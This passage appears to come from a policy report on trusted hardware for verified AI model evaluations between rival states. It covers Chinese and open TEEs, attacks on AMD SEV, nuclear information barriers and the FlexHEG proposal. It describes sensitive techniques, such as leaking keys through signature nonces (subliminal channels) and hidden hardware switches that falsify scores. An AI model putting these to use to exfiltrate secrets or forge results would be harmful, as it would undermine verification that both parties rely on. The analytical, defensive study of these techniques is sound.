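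Hygon's keys form a chain like AMD's. The root key signs a signing key, which signs each chip's endorsement key, which in turn authenticates the chip's reports. AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to sign one key per processor family, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). How Hygon stores its root key is unclear.

Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0*, the company's code for checking certificates, downloads a chip's certificate from a Hygon server but can also use a saved copy, which makes offline checking easy. The request contains only the chip's serial number, whereas AMD issues a new certificate for each firmware level. Hygon's chip key therefore apparently stays the same through firmware updates, so the two states would not have to repeat a witnessed registration after each one. But a key stolen through a flaw in old firmware would still be valid after Hygon fixed the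 flaw.

Hygon also makes an AI accelerator, the DCU. Its code on Docs.rs collects a signed report from every DCU in a machine and checks each report's fresh random number and chain of signatures up to Hygon's root key. It does not compare the measurement with an approved value or check whether certificates have been revoked, so the parties would have to add both checks. More importantly, the code does not show whether the DCU keeps the host out of its memory, as an H100 does. If it does not, the host could read the model weights even when the chip has proved its identity.

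Hygon signs and encrypts with the Chinese national algorithms. Feng (2019), in *Add Hygon SEV support*, asked the Linux developers to support them. Bonzini (2019), who maintains Linux's virtualization software, told Hygon to convince the community that the algorithms were secure. He wrote that, as far as he knew, they could be "just as secure as double rot13", a joke cipher that returns the original text. Feng replied that the signature algorithm, SM2, is also an international standard. Red Hat, an American company, already lists Hygon's CSV among the TEEs whose reports the open-source program Trustee can check.

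### Do attacks on AMD's chips work on Hygon's?

Nobody appears to have published an independent security test of CSV. Outsiders can only infer its security from the designs Hygon's chips are based on, and those designs suggest that the early chips are weak.

In 2019 researchers in Berlin used firmware flaws to extract endorsement keys from first-generation EPYC processors, the AMD server chips whose design Hygon licensed. AMD later tied the key to the firmware version. If Hygon still does not tie its keys to the firmware version, as its certificate requests suggest, a similar theft could have lasting effects.

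StackWarp, an attack made public in January 2026, affects every AMD generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. It lets a malicious host take control of a program in a protected virtual machine by changing the stack pointer, which tracks where the program keeps its working data (The Hacker News, 2026). One faulty signature was enough to recover a private key (The Hacker News, 2026). AMD released fixes in July and October 2025. The reports on StackWarp don't mention Hygon, which would need its own fixes because its chips run its own firmware.

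AMD has also acknowledged a leak of protected data in its first three server generations, and its fix works only on the third, with SEV-SNP. Hygon has no licence for that generation. Jiang writes that under CSV3 the host can't tamper with a virtual machine's registers, so CSV3 may close the same gap, but CSV2 might not. Another attack infers secrets from a processor's power consumption, and AMD lists the first EPYC generation as affected. AMD responded that SEV-ES was never meant to withstand a fully malicious host.

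Some attacks on AMD's chips probably don't carry over directly to Hygon's. One diverted entries from AMD's table of memory owners, which is part of SEV-SNP, and the theft of the attestation secret from Milan chips depends on flaws in Milan's own start-up code. TEE.fail is harder to judge, but Jiang mentions no counter in the memory encryption that would prevent it on Hygon's chips. Anyone with a Hygon server and the right interposer could test whether the attack works.

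Chinese rules restrict sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners, which may partly explain why there is no public test. There also seem to be no independent tests of the Huawei designs, Penglai or HyperEnclave. Their designers wrote the available security analyses.

### Huawei's processors and accelerators

Huawei's Kunpeng processors use Arm technology. Arm's newest TEE needs new hardware, but *virtCCA* (2023) describes a way to run confidential virtual machines with TrustZone. This older Arm feature divides a processor into a normal and a secure world. A small program in the secure world keeps the virtual machines apart. It can't read the platform's attestation key, which stays in protected hardware, but it has a second key for signing each virtual machine's report. Kunpeng's *Obtaining the Remote Attestation Report* gives customers instructions for a feature that appears to work similarly.

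Huawei's cloud division also sells an enclave called QingTian. Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* says that the company's own certificate authority signs the attestation reports. The host therefore holds the root key, so the reports give no protection against a dishonest host.

The most relevant Chinese design for a large model is a prototype from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and the Swiss university ETH. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, changed the firmware of an Ascend 910A so that it could protect a model without any TEE on the central processor. On an Nvidia machine the weights pass through a second maker's processor in readable form. Here, they stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator:

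1. The model owner and the evaluator each agree on a separate secret key with the accelerator, which proves its identity with a root key that Huawei put into its fuses during manufacture.
2. The host copies the encrypted weights, program code and questions into the accelerator's memory.
3. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory.
4. It checks that nobody has changed the code or the order of the tasks, since the host could otherwise insert a command to copy out the weights.
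5. It decrypts the weights, code and questions, and runs the model.
6. It encrypts the answers with the evaluator's key before the host can copy them.

With 2,000-token inputs, this slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 0.028%. But the chip has only 32 gigabytes of memory, and a 13-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on longer inputs. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would need at least 32 of these chips, and the design doesn't cover the links between chips. Newer Ascend chips have more memory, but it is unclear whether Huawei has put this protection into any of them.

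The design would also need changes for a treaty. It sends the evaluator the model's raw output, which reveals far more about the weights than a score from 0 to 500, so the parties would have to add a grading program inside the accelerator. The model owner encrypts the program code as well as the weights, so the evaluator can't read what will run. Dhar and colleagues also assume that the cloud company provides the certificate system the other parties use to recognise a genuine accelerator, which rival states could hardly leave to the host.

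### A root of trust outside the processor

*HyperEnclave* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an enclave that does not rely on the processor's maker for its attestation key. It combines virtualization, a feature of most server processors that can keep programs apart, with a separate chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). In China, that chip could presumably be a Trusted Cryptography Module.

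As the machine starts, it records each piece of software in the TPM, ending with a monitor of about 7,500 lines of code. The monitor takes the highest level of privilege and demotes the operating system before any ordinary program runs. It then creates a signing key and records the public half in the TPM. When an enclave starts, the monitor measures it and signs the measurement. A remote party checks this signature and the TPM's signed record of the start-up. The processor's maker can't forge this evidence because it doesn't have the TPM's key. The monitor is also short enough that two governments could realistically read all of its code.

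But the enclave still runs on the processor, so a malicious processor could read the questions or change the score without forging anything. Using the TPM also requires trusting its maker. A host that attached a device to the TPM's connection could also start altered software and send the TPM the expected measurements. Jia and colleagues exclude physical attacks during start-up from their threat model. They suggest, among other things, starting the machine only under the supervision of a trusted party, and guards from both states could take that role.

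In tests, HyperEnclave ran on AMD EPYC 7601 processors, with 24 gigabytes of memory for enclaves and no accelerator. It slowed a common database program by about 5%. A large financial-technology company has used it for real work.

A compromise is to require both signatures. CNCF (2025), an open-source software foundation, describes a system that combines the processor's report with one from a TPM whose key is certified by a third-party authority. It says the first version is in production on Hygon's CSV, with work under way for Intel and AMD. A treaty office could be that authority. If the parties required both reports, a forger would need keys from two chips, but the secrets would be no safer from the processor itself.

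Penglai, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is further from use. Its code is open, but whoever manufactured a chip for it would install the root key, so the code alone is not enough to establish who controls the system. A research design called sNPU adds an AI accelerator to Penglai. According to a comparison by Dhar and colleagues, the accelerator has a root of trust and a secure start-up but no remote attestation, so a foreign government could not check it from a distance.

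### Would Washington allow American weights on a Chinese chip?

American policy suggests that the United States would be very reluctant to accept Chinese enclaves. The Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019 and Hygon a month later. Ant Group doesn't appear to be on the list, but its HyperEnclave needs another company's processor and TPM. The list restricts what people may send to a listed company, so it wouldn't stop an American laboratory from buying a Hygon server. But sending Hygon controlled technical information to fix a flaw could require a licence, which the department would probably refuse.

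In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D accelerators could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made the chips in violation of those rules. The Ascend-CC prototype uses the 910A, an older chip that the department did not name. An American AI company would want explicit permission from its government before running anything on one of the newer chips.

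Federal purchasing law is another obstacle. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act bars federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecommunications equipment and from contracting with companies that use it as a substantial part of any system. Lawyers could argue over whether an AI server counts as telecommunications equipment, but an AI company with government contracts would not want to be the test case. From December 2027, another law will bar agencies from buying many products that contain chips from SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer reported to make Huawei's recent processors.

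The US government wrote these rules and could make an exception for a treaty machine, so they matter more as evidence of its attitude than as legal barriers. They also address somewhat different dangers. A Huawei router sits in a live network for years, where it could spy or fail on command, whereas a verification machine would run a few tests without being connected to anything.

The location of a Chinese chip therefore matters a great deal. If it were in China, the host could use a backdoor to get the weights, and the United States would almost certainly refuse to accept the chip. If it were in a shielded room in the American company's own building, the chip might read the weights, but it would be hard to get them out because almost nothing leaves the room except a score and a signature.

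A signature is enough to leak a key, however. To make an SM2 signature (r, s), the chip picks a random 256-bit number k and combines it with its private key d. Anyone who knows d can work backwards:

k = s(1 + d) + r·d (mod n)

where n is a published constant. A malicious chip could use the key to the weights in place of k. The signature would look normal, and if Hygon had kept a copy of d, it could read off the key. The signature algorithms on American chips allow the same trick. The American company's defence is to make sure that the encrypted weights never leave its building, because the key is useless without them, and to keep or destroy the chip afterwards.

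With these precautions, a Chinese chip in an American building could be less dangerous to the weights than one might expect from its origin. The chip could still sign a falsely high score, and the company couldn't disprove it without seeing the questions. Beijing would take a risk too, since the secrecy of its 500 questions would depend on a Chinese chip withstanding attacks by American specialists with physical access to it. No Chinese accelerator on sale has publicly documented protection for a model of this size.

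A Chinese-rooted enclave seems more plausible for the opposite test, in which American evaluators examine an unreleased Chinese model. The United States would then risk leaked test questions and a falsified score, but not the weights of its own models. Many Chinese models have public weights, and American evaluators can already run any test on those in the United States.

### TikTok's evaluation tool

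TikTok, the video app created by China's ByteDance, has already built something close to the machine in the worked case, with American roots of trust. It began the project, called ManaTEE, in 2024. Sun and Choi write in *ManaTEE* that the owner of a model loads it into an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor, both sides agree on a test script, and the enclave signs the results. The attestation report includes a hash of the model and carries the hardware vendor's signature. ManaTEE is now open source under the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

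ManaTEE shows that TikTok's engineers find American enclaves good enough to protect commercial secrets, but it is little evidence that Beijing would agree. TikTok operates outside China and offers the tool to business partners and regulators, most of whom have no reason to fear that Washington will compel Intel to forge a certificate.

TikTok's dealings with Washington are a better guide to how states treat technical safeguards. The company offered to keep American users' data on servers run by the American company Oracle, and to let Oracle inspect its source code. Congress still passed a law in April 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Part of the worry was that Beijing could influence what Americans watch, a risk that an isolated test machine doesn't pose. But American officials also doubted that anyone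 could reliably check so much constantly changing code. A verification enclave's software can at least stay small and fixed.

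## How arms-control inspectors handled electronics they did not trust

Nuclear inspectors had to choose between untrusted devices decades before anyone proposed an AI enclave. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, they need a radiation detector, which one side has to supply. The host could rig its own detector to approve a fake, and the inspectors could bring one that secretly records the warhead's design. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection site can produce a green light whenever it likes.

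When Russian inspectors visited the United States in the early 2000s, the Americans would not let them examine classified weapon components and showed them a detector's green light instead. In Glaser's account, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, one of the Russians replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

### Seismic data the host could read but not forge

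An easier version of the problem came up in 1970s talks on limiting underground nuclear tests. A seismic station in the host's territory records ground movements and sends the readings to the other side. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* reports that the American weapons laboratory built an unattended station of this kind in less than 18 months. The monitoring side worries that the host will alter the readings to hide a test. Encryption would prevent that, but then the host couldn't tell what else the station was sending.

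Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, worked on this problem for nearly two decades. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a way to authenticate messages without keeping them secret. Suppose each reading is 48 bits long. The station adds 16 zeros to the end and encrypts all 64 bits as one block, using a key that the host doesn't have. The host has a second key that can only decrypt messages. Before forwarding each message, the host decrypts it and confirms that it contains only the expected reading and the 16 zeros. An encrypted message made up by the host has a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to a block that ends in 16 zeros.

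Systems that used a single key for both jobs were less satisfactory. The host could have forged a message if it had the key in advance, so it could receive the key only after each message had gone out. It therefore had to trust the station for one message at a time.

### Extra bits in a valid signature

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan that the United States was considering in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each message needed a signature that the Soviets could check and the Americans couldn't forge. Simmons realised that the signature could reveal the silo's location even if the message didn't.

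In Simmons's simplest example, two encryption keys work with the same decryption key. The host decrypts the message and finds what it expected. The receiver also learns one extra bit by working out which encryption key the sender chose. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

A signature scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal has room for many more bits. The signer has a secret key u and picks a new random number r for each message m. The signature is a pair of numbers, x and y:

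x = wʳ (mod p)

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here p is a prime number and w is an agreed base, and the signer solves the second equation for y. Anyone can check the signature with the public key k = wᵘ (mod p), because a valid one satisfies

kˣ · xʸ = wᵐ (mod p)

Take p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, so that the public key is 17, and let m = 1 mean "missile present". If the sensor picks r = 3, the signature is (10, 21). If it picks r = 5, the signature is (20, 3). Both are valid, and the American host learns from either one only that the missile is there. But a Soviet receiver who knows u can calculate

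r = (m − ux) / y (mod 22)

and gets 3 from the first signature and 5 from the second. The two sides of the Soviet operation could have agreed beforehand that 3 means the northern half of the field and 5 the southern half.

With numbers this small, the host could find r by trying every possibility. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so there are far too many possibilities to try. Simmons writes that by 1998 a single signature could hide a couple of hundred bits. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

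The receiver needs the secret key and could therefore also forge signatures, but that hardly matters if one government both builds the sensor and receives its messages. *The Newton Channel* (Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues) describes a slower method that doesn't require sharing the key. The signer tries different values of r until the last ten bits of x match the hidden message, which takes about a thousand attempts.

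The host's best protection is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, because the signer then cannot hide information in its choice of signature. An enclave needs the same protection, since a malicious chip could otherwise use its signature to leak the key to the weights.

Simmons eventually concluded that the problem of trustworthy data had a complete technical solution. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he proposed linking several authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can then forge a message undetected unless all the parties collude, and outsiders can also confirm the data are authentic. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos later recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations in the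 test-ban monitoring network.

But Simmons assumed that the sensor would produce accurate readings and that any cheating would happen to the data afterwards. A host that controls the sensor can supply false readings, and every signature on them will still be valid. In an enclave, the chip that calculates the score takes the place of the sensor, so several signatures on a false score would only prove that nobody had changed it after the chip produced it.

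### Information barriers

Warhead inspectors can't assume that a sensor's readings are genuine. Since the late 1980s they have tried to build information barriers, devices that measure something secret and show only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two checks that each device has to pass. The host has to be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets (certification), and the inspectors have to be sure that the light reflects a real measurement and that the host can't change the result with a hidden switch (authentication).

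Some barriers check attributes, such as whether an object contains at least a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare an object's radiation with a template, a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as real. Templates allow faster measurements and simpler detectors, but the template is secret and somebody has to store it.

Most of the designers said they wanted simple devices, but few built them:

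| Device | Developer | Processor | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Intel 186 and a configurable chip | Custom |
| AMS/IB | US researchers, for the Trilateral Initiative | Intel 386 and 486, in five computers | DOS and Windows |
| NG-AMS | US researchers | PC processor, with an 8-bit chip for the barrier | Windows XP, with custom code for the barrier |
| TRIS | Sandia | 586-class, in two computers | DOS and custom code |
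| UK-Norway device | British and Norwegian laboratories | 8-bit ATmega2560 | Custom and public |
| IBX | Kütt and Glaser's team | ARM processor and a configurable chip | Linux and Python |

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways for the agency to check material from nuclear weapons without learning classified details. American researchers built the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier (AMS/IB) to support this work. It measured six attributes with a gamma-ray detector and a neutron detector. Four computers collected the data, and a fifth combined the results and communicated with the user.

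This protected the host's secrets better than it reassured the inspectors. Even if Russian or IAEA specialists had been allowed to take the system apart, they would have found Intel processors with at least hundreds of thousands of transistors, and commercial software whose source code they couldn't read. Kütt and Glaser point out that the commercial electronics in such systems often contain extra microcontrollers with proprietary firmware.

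The initiative ended without the agency inspecting any weapons material in this way. Politics was a major reason, so the outcome is not a clear test of the technology. But the successor system still ran Windows XP, although its designers moved the barrier itself to a much simpler 8-bit chip. A third version never reached the prototype stage.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007, the first time a state with nuclear weapons had done this kind of research with a state without them. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype from the joint design, and two Norwegian research institutes built the other. Each prototype had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit that showed a green or red light and then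 deleted its data.

The designers used ordinary commercial parts and divided the unit into modules. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and could then examine the one it removed. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. Both governments had the design and later published the software and circuit diagrams.

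The team could not use real weapons data because Britain has a treaty obligation not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. The UK government says the team substituted cobalt-60, a common radioactive material, so that everyone could discuss the technical problems freely.

The first field test was a June 2009 exercise with the roles reversed. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". Torland searched the inspectors with a metal detector, gave them numbered notepads and read their notes. It also supplied all the equipment in the secure area, and its staff made the measurements while the inspectors watched. Both prototypes worked. But nobody authenticated Torland's equipment, so the exercise left out the hardest part for the inspectors.

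In a second exercise, held at the Atomic Weapons Establishment in 2010, Norwegians acted as the inspectors. The host put security first and withheld the building plans and details of the containers. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors never settled on an inspection strategy because they could not tell whether the host could fool the detector. A well-designed device was not enough, because the inspectors knew too little about the room and the container.

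The team then moved on to plutonium. The new version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. In 2012 it measured samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. The team improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014. In their 2015 paper, the two governments claim that the device can confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. They say that interpreting its results on an unknown object in a working facility remains a challenge.

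### Choosing units by lot

These projects suggest a procedure for sharing a device. The two sides design it together, build several identical units and draw lots to decide how each is used. They use one unit in the inspection, and the inspectors take another away to dismantle. The host can draw a third and search it for a hidden transmitter. The host keeps the unit used in the inspection, because its memory may still contain secrets.

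The exercises tried only parts of this. In 2010 the host supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection, according to UK government slides (2012).

The lots matter because a cheating host has to decide which units to tamper with before it knows which one the inspectors will use. If it has tampered with t of n units, and the inspectors dismantle one, the chance that the host gets away with it is

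P = (t / n) × (n − t) / (n − 1)

If the inspectors dismantle one of ten units, the host does best by tampering with five. It then has about a 28% chance of success and a 50% chance that the inspectors dismantle a rigged unit. If the inspectors dismantle five units, the host does best by tampering with only one. Its chance of success falls to 10%, and its chance of getting caught is still 50%.

This calculation assumes that anyone who dismantles a rigged unit will notice the rigging. It also assumes that the host can't swap units after the draw, so the inspectors need to seal the chosen unit and watch it. They can't correct a mistake later, because they never get to examine the unit that made the measurement. Kütt and Glaser say that high confidence in a result could require access to the equipment after the inspection, which no host has yet allowed for equipment that measured a classified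 object.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser propose using electronics so old and simple that nobody could plausibly have sabotaged them with inspections in mind. Their second information barrier, IBX II, runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors and runs at about 1 megahertz.

Kütt and Glaser make two arguments for the 6502. The chip has very little room for a hidden switch. Its designers would also have had to plan, in the 1970s, to defeat a treaty device that nobody had yet designed, and their sabotage would have had to go unnoticed ever since. Hobbyists have photographed the chip's circuits, reconstructed its wiring and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other processor may be as well understood at this level.

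The computer is fast enough for the job. A detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes, and the program sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the count Mᵢ in each group with the template's count Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A large value means the object differs from the template. The team took 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium-137 added, and the two sets of results clearly differed. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, so specialists from both sides could read all of it in a few days.

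The device has two circuit boards newer than its processor, one to power the detector and one to digitize its signals, and a cheat could tamper with those instead. Kütt and Glaser, who designed the boards, published the plans for both, but the power board uses a commercial module, which they say would be easy to replace with separate parts.

A cheat could also put a modern chip inside an old-looking package. Since a company still makes the 6502, the model number alone doesn't show that a chip is old. Kütt and Glaser plan to study X-ray microscopy and ways of confirming a part's age. Their experiment used laboratory sources inside a mock warhead, so it shows that the computer can do the calculation but not that two governments would accept it.

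### Can anyone prove that a device has no vulnerabilities?

Some writers on AI verification repeat a claim from arms control that no accepted method can prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. The claim describes the state of the art and rests mainly on experience, not on a mathematical theorem. Kütt and Glaser find that, after about thirty years of research, nobody has demonstrated an information barrier that satisfies both the host and the inspectors. But most of the prototypes used complicated commercial hardware, and few governments were pressing for a finished product, so this record doesn't show that the task is impossible.

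Research on software supports the same conclusion. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that developers never treat a protection as final, but keep looking for evidence against it and repairing the flaws they find. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that even a modest program with no outside connections has far too many possible vulnerabilities for anyone to check them all.

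Mathematicians have proved that certain small programs do exactly what their specifications require, and chip designers use similar methods on parts of their circuits. But these proofs cover a model of the system, and an attacker can use something the model leaves out. For example, a proof about Intel's attestation program alone would not have ruled out TEE.fail.

According to Research Features, Virgil Gligor of Carnegie Mellon University shows that a simple verifier can establish a root of trust in software unconditionally, with no secrets, no trusted hardware module and no assumed limit on the attacker's abilities. If he is right, inspectors could know that a device starts without malicious software. They would still need to know that its circuits behave as the published design specifies, because a dishonest maker could have altered them.

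That last step is unsolved for advanced chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking whether a scanned chip matches its design code as an open research problem. The German and Belgian team's inspection worked best on older chips.

The claim therefore seems right for a modern processor from a factory one side doesn't trust. It may be too pessimistic for a chip as simple as the 6502, since two governments could check every transistor against a public diagram. They also don't need a perfect proof. It may be enough for the lots to make it likely that a cheat would get caught.

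### What fails with billions of transistors

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. An inspector checking one transistor per second would need 71 minutes for the 6502 and about 2,500 years for the H100. Software can do this much faster, but there is no public diagram of an H100 to start from.

The 6502, an old processor, is too slow to do the enclave's main work. It has no multiplication circuit, so it needs roughly 100 steps to multiply two small numbers. At a million steps per second, a model that used a trillion parameters for every word would take about three years per word. A vintage computer could still do a small job at the enclave's exit, such as passing on a number from 0 to 500 and blocking everything else. This would limit leaks but wouldn't show whether the number was true.

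A confidential GPU's age is no reason to trust it, because by the time Hopper came out in 2022, any intelligence agency could see that such chips would hold valuable secrets. GPUs older than Hopper are less suspect, but they have no confidential mode.

Drawing lots still helps against tampering with individual machines, but not, as with the 100 servers, against a flaw that they all share.

A hidden switch would also be much easier to operate in an enclave than in IBX II. IBX II reduces everything it measures to 12 counts, which leaves a cheating host little room to send the device a secret signal. An enclave loads a trillion weights that the model owner has chosen, and any short sequence among them could be the signal that makes a rigged chip lower the score. The evaluator can't search for it because the weights are secret. Testing the machine beforehand on a public model with a known score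 wouldn't reveal the switch, since the signal would be absent.

The rule about who keeps the used unit also needs to change. In a warhead inspection, the host can safely keep the device because only the host has secrets at stake. An enclave's processor has held both the American company's weights and the Chinese institute's questions, so neither side can let the other keep it.

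## Jointly designed and third-country hardware

If the United States and China won't rely on each other's chips, they could design one together or buy one from a third country. Such hardware may not be neutral, because a chip goes through at least six stages before it reaches the test machine, and a different company or government may control each stage.

| Stage | Who controls it for a leading AI chip | What a cheat could do there |
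|---|---|---|
| Design | Mostly American companies, plus Huawei and others in China | Put a backdoor in the logic |
| Design tools | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA | Change the circuit while converting it into a layout |
| Fabrication | Mostly TSMC in Taiwan | Alter the layout or the dopants |
| Packaging | TSMC and contractors, with memory from South Korea and the United States | Add or swap a component |
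| Key installation | The chip's maker, often at a contractor's test plant | Copy the keys |
| Transport | Freight companies and customs officers | Swap the chip or tamper with it |

Even if the parties designed a chip together, they would still depend on outside suppliers for the design software. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics of Oregon, belongs to a German group. Their software turns the engineers' code into a map of transistors and wires, so a tampered copy could add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the code. The parties could catch much of this tampering by checking the finished layout against the code with another supplier's tool, but that would not help if they lost access to the tools. In May 2025 the US government told the tool companies to stop selling to China without a licence, then withdrew the restriction about five weeks later.

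Hardware can also be tampered with in transit. A 2010 document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, planting devices in it and sending it on. Joint custody from the factory onwards would prevent this, and a treaty office could install the keys, but the four earlier stages are harder to share.

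### Open designs for a root of trust

The two governments wouldn't have to start from nothing, because several groups have published designs for a root of trust.

OpenTitan is a small security chip that Google and its partners have developed in public since 2019. The British nonprofit lowRISC manages the project, which publishes the code for the chip's logic, the firmware and the tests for both. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, began producing the chip in 2025, and Google has since put it in some Chromebooks. But the public code leaves out the parts that depend on the factory, such as the flash memory, the analogue sensors that detect voltage glitches and the final layout. An inspector examining the chip under a microscope would need that layout, so the two governments would have to get it from Nuvoton and its suppliers.

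Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a block of circuitry inside a larger chip, such as a processor or a GPU. It measures the firmware that the larger chip loads, then signs the measurement. Its code is public. An owner can add random data after delivery, so a maker with a copy of the original secret can't calculate every key. The Taiwanese company ASPEED has built Caliptra into a chip for managing servers, and AMD has announced plans to use it. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs came out before the first version of Caliptra was finished.

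Like Penglai, Keystone is a TEE for RISC-V processors. A small program called the security monitor runs with the highest privilege and uses the processor's memory-protection registers to separate the enclaves. Researchers have run Keystone on commercial boards, but those boards had no suitable built-in key, so its team at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated the root of trust in the start-up code. Keystone is a research framework and doesn't include an accelerator for large models.

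None of these designs makes the accelerator trustworthy. If the two governments mounted an OpenTitan chip that they had both inspected next to an H100, the chip could check the GPU's firmware at start-up and sign a report with a key that neither Nvidia nor Washington has. This would guard against a compelled certificate, which is probably the easiest way for a maker to cheat. But the H100 would still hold the weights unencrypted and compute the answers. If Nvidia had added a circuit that lowers the score when it receives a certain signal, the firmware measurement would be the same as on an unmodified GPU, and the OpenTitan chip would sign the false score.

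Moving the open design inside the GPU, as Caliptra does, protects the connection between them. But the GPU's maker then also produces the open block's layout, and inspectors would have to take apart a GPU to see whether the maker had changed the block.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

One proposal would control everything that goes in and out of the AI chip, because the chip itself may be untrustworthy. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) developed the original concept, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG). An early outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), already included firmware updates that several parties have to sign. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency, presents a fuller version. This version would seal each AI chip, or a small group of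 chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, whose design anyone could read.

In the worked case, a FlexHEG machine might operate like this:

1. The encrypted weights and questions arrive at the guarantee processor, which is on the only data path into the enclosure.
2. The guarantee processor decrypts them and passes them to the GPU.
3. While the model runs, the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the GPU's calculations.
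4. It releases the score, signed with its own key, and blocks everything else.
5. If somebody cuts into the enclosure, a mesh of fine wires in the wall registers the damage and the device wipes its keys. It could also destroy the GPU, for example by sending a surge of voltage through it.

This protects the secrets better than an open chip beside the GPU does, because a rigged GPU can read the weights but has no data connection to the outside. It might still leak information through its power use.

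It is less clear how well the design protects the score. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU. It could then check about one calculation in 192. To turn a true score of 212 into 40, a rigged GPU would have to spoil 172 answers. If it altered one calculation for each, the guarantee processor would catch at least one with a probability of

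1 − (191/192)¹⁷² ≈ 59%

This assumes that the GPU can't predict the checks and that the guarantee processor sees the true contents of the GPU's memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify what the guarantee processor reads.

### What the proposal assumes about attackers

For treaties, Petrie and Aarne assume that the attackers are member states that want to cheat in secret, and that some of them may have helped design the device. Such a state could, for instance, steer the design towards an enclosure vulnerable to one type of laser. Petrie and Aarne consider such flaws very hard to rule out.

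Baker and colleagues also think that states can probably break the best enclosures available today. IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the highest American certification for tamper resistance, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. However, a hardware security expert told the team that researchers had broken the hardware security modules they obtained. An AI chip is also harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall to cool it.

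Petrie and Aarne want to make cheating not worthwhile for most states, and they don't expect perfect security. That standard is sensible for a limit on training, where a cheat might have to alter thousands of chips without anyone noticing. An enclave is a harder case because, as they acknowledge, one compromised device may be enough to steal a model.

### The timetable

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that this would take 2 to 4 years if engineers could easily add it to existing machines, and 3.7 to 7.9 years if they had to build it into new AI chips. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), an earlier report on the idea suggested that about 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing prototypes.

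The longest estimate allows 1 to 4 years to change the chip designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in leading AI development. Only the first part applies to an enclave, because it needs just eight GPUs. Petrie and colleagues point out that even prototype quantities could allow evaluations that other countries can verify. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years and that adapting existing tamper-evident methods would take 2 to 10, which two governments could easily afford.

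Later work mostly discusses the proposal without reporting a working system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects the full mechanisms to arrive mainly in new chips, while older chips run for years with limited or no guarantees. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also treats FlexHEG as a proposed architecture. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which measures a chip's power use. Power measurements can help show what kind of work a chip is doing, but not whether a score is true.

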